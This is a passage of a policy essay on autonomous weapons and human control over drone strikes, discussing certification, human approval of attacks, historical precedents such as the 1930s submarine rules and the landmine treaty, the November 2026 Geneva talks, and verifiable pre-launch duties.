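The drone also has to know where it is. If its position error grows by 2 percent of the distance flown, the error reaches 200 metres after ten kilometres. To be sure of staying inside a one-kilometre cell, the drone must then treat the outer 200 metres as out of bounds, which leaves only 36 percent of the area. After 25 kilometres, the error is 500 metres and no usable area remains. Carey would withhold certification from drones whose error is too large for the cell. Comparing the ground with stored images can keep the error down, but small cells may still not work for the cheapest drones.

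Certification may fail because testers cannot anticipate every disguise and decoy. An enemy who learns which shapes a drone attacks will change those shapes. The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt, and proof that programmers can correct a weapon quickly. The Senate draft would add a central record of failures and near misses. All of this requires enough testers, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

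Nobody can recall the drone if the crew learn five minutes after launch that a convoy of evacuees has taken the road. Carey relies on the time limit and the restrictive fallback, which contain the damage but don't prevent it. Giving the drone a receiver would partly solve this problem. A powerful transmitter far behind the front could broadcast a coded recall order, and neither the drone nor its launch crew would have to send anything. The enemy could jam the broadcast, but it would then block an order that protects people on its own side of the front. An army that removes every antenna to save money or weight gives up this option.

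Even with good records, investigators won't find a culprit if the commander and the testers were all careful, but the same is true of many conventional attacks. The scheme still makes it harder for everyone involved to say that somebody else made the decision.

### The case for judging each attack

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that a person has to make the decision to kill in close ground combat. He bases this on his own worst decision, which he made in August 2009 while leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place, wounding two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

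Ramos argues that software would have been even less suited to the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. Software compares the image with patterns it has learned. Ramos would welcome AI that combines reports and points out contradictions, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He does not expect more data or computing power to let software match soldiers' judgment in ground combat.

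This is a strong argument against authorising a drone in advance to attack people in a town. It is weaker when the targets are armoured vehicles on a closed military road, where little depends on reading anyone's intentions. His story also shows that human judgment can fail, since he had experienced soldiers, several sources of information and a radio, and still got it wrong. But his presence did guarantee that somebody understood the decision and answered for it.

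The reply to Ramos is that an approval given in seconds under fire may involve no judgment. Carey thinks such an approval often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers in the loop had about a minute to decide whether it was about to hit them, and they relied mostly on the system's classification.

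People can also err when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing, but sailors under stress told the captain it was descending toward them. The two disasters don't settle whether a person should approve each attack, but they suggest that approval does little to prevent mistakes when the person is frightened, short of time and unable to check what they are told.

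Davidovic sees a problem even when operators have plenty of time to decide. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the operators reject correct recommendations, the developers change the display. In her example, operators distrust the software whenever a target stands near something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting detail, and the operators begin to agree with the software. Accuracy improves, but the operators become less able to notice when the software is wrong.

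She also doubts that choosing one target differs morally from drawing a box and defining the targets inside it, provided that the information is equally good. That condition is hard to meet, because a controller looking at a truck knows what is beside it, while a commander who drew the box an hour ago has to rely on the software to detect it. The two choices are nearly equivalent when nothing important is likely to change, as with a radar on an empty hill.

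An army could test whether its controllers are judging the software's recommendations or just approving them. In training, it could mix known mistakes, such as ambulances labelled as military trucks, into the recommendations and count how many the controllers reject. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. A controller who approves everything is right 95 percent of the time but prevents none of the mistakes. One who rejects four of the five, and few of the correct recommendations, improves on the software. Repeating the test with less time for each decision would show how quickly that benefit disappears.

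Danger to controllers can weaken human control even when an army keeps them in the loop. A controller who expects a drone to come through the dugout roof has a strong reason to approve a strike quickly and leave. One working from another city can take longer, consult a colleague, and refuse without risking their own life. Moving controllers out of reach therefore protects civilians too, as long as the video is good enough and commanders don't use the added safety to demand more strikes per hour.

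### Four hard cases

The accounts disagree most about weapons that combine real human judgment with gaps in it.

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Red Cross limits | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Clear tracing, almost no tracking | Fails: nobody can intervene | Excluded |
| Munition that hunts radars | Partial tracking, clear tracing | Suitable target, but no supervision | Autonomous, needs senior review |
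| Strikes approved in seconds | May fail both | Doesn't count as autonomous | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Probably fails tracking | Fails: civilians present | Depends on how the crew set the target |

A traditional contact mine explodes against any ship that strikes it, whether warship or ferry. Laying one is the crudest form of pre-launch authorisation, and that authorisation may last for months or years. A 1907 treaty accepted such mines but restricted them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose, drifting ones had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and states had to warn shipping of the danger as soon as military needs allowed. Because the mines couldn't respond to the presence of civilians, the law tried to keep civilians away. Carey cites declared minefields as a precedent for his map, but the precedent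 is discouraging in some respects because mines often outlast the reasons for laying them.

The Israeli Harpy circles over an area chosen before launch and dives at radars it detects. Military radars emit fairly distinctive signals, which makes them easier to identify than military trucks on camera. But the Harpy can't detect an ambulance parked beside the antenna, and Davidovic notes concern about its inability to assess harm to bystanders. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a weapon sent to attack any radar of a given type is autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group". The same weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the operator has already located one radar and fires so that the weapon will probably find only that one. It seems right that the category depends on what the operator knew.

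Controllers who approve strikes in seconds under bombardment get the least scrutiny, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous when a person selects each target, and so needs no senior review for autonomy. Yet the software may be making every real choice, while the controller understands too little to meet the tracing condition. A commander who studies a road for an hour before releasing an autonomous drone exercises more judgment but needs far more permission. Reviewers could correct this by testing the conditions in which people approve attacks as carefully as they test the software.

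In Zaporizhzhia, a person apparently chose a petrol station and the drone's software chose something to hit there. If the crew meant the propane tanks at that station, an American lawyer could argue that they had selected a specific group of targets and that the drone was only semi-autonomous, but if the drone would have attacked any object on its list, it was autonomous. Under Carey's scheme, a cell full of flats should have had a very low ceiling on autonomy, and the drone should not have chosen anything.

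But the drone hit a wall before it reached whatever it had selected, and it might well have hit the same wall if a person had entered the exact position of a tank before launch. A person made the most important decision, which was to send an unreliable drone with a warhead into an inhabited city.

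## Whether oversight rules survive when obeying them costs lives

According to this argument, rules requiring human oversight do not survive when obeying them gets an army's own people killed. This can happen in several ways, some much worse for civilians than others. A government that requires a controller to approve every strike can repeal the rule or openly ignore it. It can also keep the wording but make it meaningless, for example by letting controllers approve whatever the software suggests, or by counting the loading of a target list before launch as "approval". Or it can replace the rule with one that soldiers can obey under fire, such as a duty to limit where and for how long a drone may hunt for targets.

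An oversight rule that has lost its force and one that has been rewritten can look alike on paper, because both may allow a drone to attack with nobody watching. A practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the rule still stops attacks that the army would like to make. For example, a commander loses some targets if the rule keeps autonomous drones off a road while villagers are using it, but loses none if any launch by an authorised officer satisfies the rule.

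An army can also make an oversight rule ineffective without anyone intending to. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. This fairly describes someone who has a few seconds to accept or reject a target that a machine has found, but it is too sweeping, because a controller flying a drone by fibre-optic cable often has no software recommendation to defer to.

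### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

The closest precedent is a rule for surface warships that the London Naval Treaty extended to submarines in 1930. Submarines could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was close by. When most of the treaty was about to expire in 1936, governments restated the rule in a separate protocol with no end date, and Germany joined that November.

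A submarine that obeyed the rule gave up concealment, its main protection. The captain had to surface, order the merchant ship to stop, and wait while people climbed into boats. A single shell through the hull could leave the submarine unable to dive. Britain had exploited this in the First World War by hiding guns on ships that looked like ordinary merchant ships, and these sank more than ten German submarines. Submarines also had no room for another ship's crew. By 1939, a merchant ship with a radio could summon aircraft while the submarine waited.

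Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the rule in at least some waters within a little over two years of the start of the Second World War. Germany began the war with orders to follow it, but on the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain said he had thought she was an armed ship. Britain then armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and, from October, to ram them. Germany lifted its restrictions in stages, and Dönitz told his captains not to rescue survivors. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

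Trying to rescue survivors could endanger a submarine. In September 1942 Werner Hartenstein's submarine sank the British liner Laconia in the South Atlantic, and he found that she had been carrying about 1,800 prisoners of war from Italy, Germany's ally. He began pulling survivors from the water and broadcast his position in plain English, promising not to attack any ship that came to help. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber attacked his submarine while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a Red Cross flag. Dönitz then ordered his captains to stop all rescue attempts.

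At the Nuremberg trial, Dönitz's lawyers argued that the safety of the submarine came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that this might be so, but that the protocol was explicit. If a captain could not rescue the crew, he had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope." They found that Dönitz had broken the protocol by ordering his captains not to rescue survivors and to sink neutral ships on sight in certain zones. They did not convict him over attacks on armed British merchant ships, which had become part of Britain's naval warning system. The judges did not count his breaches of submarine law when setting his ten-year sentence, because the British and American navies had also sunk ships on sight.

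The judges' reply applies directly to drones. Strictly speaking, the rule never forced a captain to choose between his crew and the law, because he could always leave the ship alone. Likewise, an army bound by a rule that a person must approve each strike can forgo the attack if the link fails or if approving the strike would expose the controller. Armies resist this because a truck they let pass may be carrying the shells that kill their infantry the next day.

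The rule survived the war in a changed form. The San Remo Manual, a statement of the law of naval warfare published by a group of experts in 1994, still applies the same rules to submarines as to surface ships. But it also says an enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if it does certain things, including sailing in a convoy with warships, carrying weapons that could damage a warship, or helping the enemy gather intelligence. Most British merchant ships in the Atlantic did at least one of these. The experts had in effect rewritten the rule to fit what navies had done, while still protecting ships that stay out of the fighting.

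Rules requiring human approval for drones may last longer than the submarine rule, which protected the enemy's sailors but did nothing for the navy that obeyed it. Human approval also prevents drones from hitting an army's own soldiers or being wasted on decoys, so commanders have selfish reasons to keep it as long as it works.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro has also questioned whether danger explains the collapse. In a 1997 article he compared limits on submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and chemical weapons in the Second World War. He found that a rule's clarity and age did not explain well which limits held, and he put more weight on each military's culture. The German navy saw attacks on trade as the submarine's natural job, while the British navy, built around battleships, had less interest in them. Armies on both sides in Europe kept stocks of poison gas but did not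 use it on the battlefield. If Legro is right, armies don't adopt a weapon simply because it hits targets, and officers' distrust of autonomous weapons could matter a good deal.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia, the last two through its Kaliningrad region. In 2025 all five gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and by the end of February 2026 they had left. They pointed out that Russia had never joined and that mines would help small armies hold long frontiers. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long.

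None of the five countries was at war when it left the mine ban. They left because they expected that obeying the ban would cause deaths in a future war, so a rule can lose support well before anybody dies from obeying it. They also reasoned that mines let fewer soldiers hold the same ground. Automation similarly lets fewer pilots fly the same number of drones.

But the great majority of the treaty's more than 160 members stayed in, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Leaving required six months' notice and a public debate in each country. It was harder for Ukraine, because a member that is at war when the notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension. Other governments could still see which countries had dropped the rule and object. A government that promises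 only "appropriate" human judgment can change what it considers appropriate without giving notice.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. A Chinese company had already put one of these lasers on the market, and the United States was developing another, which it cancelled in October 1995. The ban took effect in 1998. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army has made such lasers a regular part of its arsenal.

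Armies give up very little by obeying the ban on blinding lasers. A soldier who may not blind an enemy can still shoot him, and armies may use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and shoot down drones. The ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do, which engineers can examine. Governments also agreed on it before any army relied on the weapon. But the ban is narrow. In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship of shining lasers at British pilots, which was dangerous but would break the protocol only if the laser was designed to blind people permanently.

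| Rule | What obeying it costs | Had likely enemies accepted it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the crew before sinking a merchant ship | Danger to the submarine, or losing the target | Yes | Germany, Britain and the United States had abandoned it by the end of 1941 |
| No anti-personnel mines | More soldiers to hold a border | No, Russia never joined | Five of Russia's neighbours left, and most members stayed |
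| No blinding lasers | Very little | Yes | Largely held |

Three cases can't prove much, but how much people lose by obeying a rule seems to matter more than whether the enemy has signed it. The submarine rule failed even though both sides had accepted it. If so, a rule that a person must approve each strike would be more likely to survive in some parts of a war than in others. A pilot in Kyiv who hunts trucks over satellite internet loses almost as little by following it as armies do by going without blinding lasers. A crew flying by radio a few kilometres from the front is closer to Hartenstein's position.

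### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At its review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026, members had to decide whether to start negotiating an agreement on these weapons. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. The United States preferred five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate without first deciding whether the result would be binding.

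*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but his account gives the wording at each stage. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the chair's plan. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed. On Friday a new version offered a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the word "protocol", and at about 2 a.m. on Saturday they were proposing to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

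Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and other delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both terms had been removed by half past three, and members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Earlier mandates help show what that means. GGE on LAWS (2022), a report by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, quotes the 2021 mandate. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* gives the 2023 one.

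| Agreed in | What the expert group had to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The mandate's verb is no stronger than it was five years earlier, but its object has advanced from possible measures, to parts of an instrument, to a whole instrument. So the Swiss foreign ministry had some grounds for calling the mandate "a significant step forward", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was also right when it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

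The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol at that point too. Even if neither did, the protocol would take time to enter into force, and drone models in Ukraine change within months. The protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months from adoption to legal force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in December 2028 would take effect in September 2031 for the states that accepted it.

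### The draft text on human control

The expert group already has a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. Still, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

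The group adopted its final report on 4 September, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". One change was to paragraph 36, which now referred to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" clearly describes the judgment but only arguably the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it understood that humans would exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, said that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, according to the United Nations transcript of its statement.

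On Turkey's reading, an army could meet the standard with pre-launch authorisation alone. That rule might still be worthwhile if the final instrument set firm limits on targets, area and time, but without those limits almost any launch would comply.

### Where governments stand

Russia and the United States both argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Russia adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. The United States favours voluntary guidelines. In December 2025, both voted against a non-binding General Assembly resolution on these weapons. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and the resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

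China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, it called weapons "unacceptable" only if they met several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can develop in ways people did not expect. A drone that shuts itself down after forty minutes could easily fall outside that definition. China has also been inconsistent at separate summits on military AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that China endorsed the declaration at The Hague in 2023 but not the one in Seoul a year later, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed.

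Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Ukraine was not among the seven leaders, and UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes campaigners who want to leave the consensus process. Governments did this with the landmine treaty, which they negotiated outside the convention after failing to agree on a ban within it. That route could produce a clear text quickly. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and Russia's neighbours would then have the same reason to leave that they had for leaving the landmine treaty.

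### What armies say and what they do

Britain's position is unclear. In his Lieber Institute article, Carey quotes the armed forces minister as arguing both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." British forces have had weapons that could work either way for years. The Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, can search an area set before launch and pick out armoured vehicles by radar. In Afghanistan the rules required a person to choose each target, so the air force added laser guidance that let the crew do so. Britain gave up little by keeping a human in the loop there, because the Taliban could not jam the aircraft or easily shoot them down.

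Russia has said in earlier talks that people should keep control of these weapons but that each state should decide how. Its V2U drones that have no communication equipment fit that position only if choosing the software and the destination counts as control. A standard that loose would not have stopped the Zaporizhzhia strike, so this is about as clear an example as the public evidence allows of a rule that no longer restrains anything.

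Ukraine's defence ministry has a stricter written rule, which prohibits fully autonomous operation. Yet Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. The ministry may treat tests as an exception, or the rule may cover only some weapons. Publishing an exception with limits would amount to rewriting the rule. If the ministry instead lets units ignore the rule, it will remain in writing but no longer restrict what they do.

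### Whether practice changes the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that such practice creates standards as well as breaking or bending them. In work with Hendrik Huelss and others, she points to air defence, where militaries spent decades automating detection, tracking and the choice of what to shoot at. The operator's job shrank to watching a screen and approving or stopping an attack within seconds. Governments treated these systems as normal, and their example came to define acceptable human control, though no conference ever decided that this was enough. Diplomats who later write "appropriate" control into a text may only be describing what armies already do.

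American policy offers some support for this. The Pentagon's directive exempts certain supervised defences of bases and ships from review by senior officials. Carey uses one such defence, Aegis, which was meant to shoot down missiles over the sea, as the model for his proposal for drones that hunt trucks on land.

The opposing view is that a rule can survive being openly broken. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that conduct contrary to a rule should generally count as a breach, not as the beginning of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Governments still torture people, for example, but they deny it or call it something else, and the ban stands. The Nuremberg judges took a similar approach when they held Dönitz to a protocol that every major navy had broken.

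How far each side is right depends on how clear the rule is. The judges could identify Dönitz's breach because the protocol specified exactly what a captain had to do first. Nobody can identify a breach of "control and human judgment" that way, so Bode's argument is much stronger for the standard now under discussion in Geneva than for a precisely worded ban.

Complaints also help a rule survive. Ukrainian officials publicised the Zaporizhzhia strike as the work of an autonomous drone, which helps sustain the idea that the strike was wrong for reasons beyond the deaths of three civilians. But Ukraine's complaint is weaker if it is testing similar drones, just as British and American practice weakened the case against Dönitz.

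### Duties that inspectors could check without a link

Even where armies promise that a person approves each strike, outsiders can rarely check, because an explosion looks the same with or without approval. Duties that soldiers carry out before launch are easier to verify because they can leave records.

| Duty | What an inspector could examine | How an army could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Record who authorised the mission | A signed mission file kept by the unit | Lose the file or write it afterwards |
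| Stay within an area | Impact sites, compared with the file | Draw the area far too large |
| Stop after a set time | The drone's timer and the capacity of its battery | Authorise long periods |
| Never select people as targets | The software's list of target types, and tests on images of people | Change the software after the inspection |

An attack drone destroys its own logs when it explodes, so the important record has to stay on the ground. A headquarters could sign each mission file before the crew leaves for the front, and engineers could build drones that cannot fly without a signed file. If the headquarters also kept a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever anybody alters the contents, a unit could not rewrite the limits after a bad strike without being detected. None of this requires a transmission from the launch site.

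Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of flights. Suppose an army launches 10,000 autonomous drones a month and 1 percent of them break their limits. If inspectors pick 300 missions at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This works only if the inspectors choose the missions themselves and somebody has recorded where the drones hit.

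A ban on autonomous weapons selecting people as targets has the clearest wording, and the Red Cross has asked for one since 2021. Enemy investigators could sometimes check compliance from wreckage, as Ukrainian officials did when they found code listing target types on the computer from Zaporizhzhia. But that computer was unencrypted, and an army with something to hide would encrypt its own. Obeying the ban would also require Ukraine to give up autonomous attacks on its most common target, because Russia now attacks largely with small groups of infantry. And the ban would not protect people in vehicles, such as a truck driver or a family in a van that the software mistakes for a truck.

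The convention has no inspectors, so for now armies or the allies who supply them would have to do most of the checking. Ukraine already has part of a system for this, because its units need proof of each strike to earn points toward new equipment. The ministry could refuse points for any autonomous strike that lacked a signed mission file or went outside the limits set in it. Units would then have a reason to keep honest records, at least of the strikes they wanted credit for.
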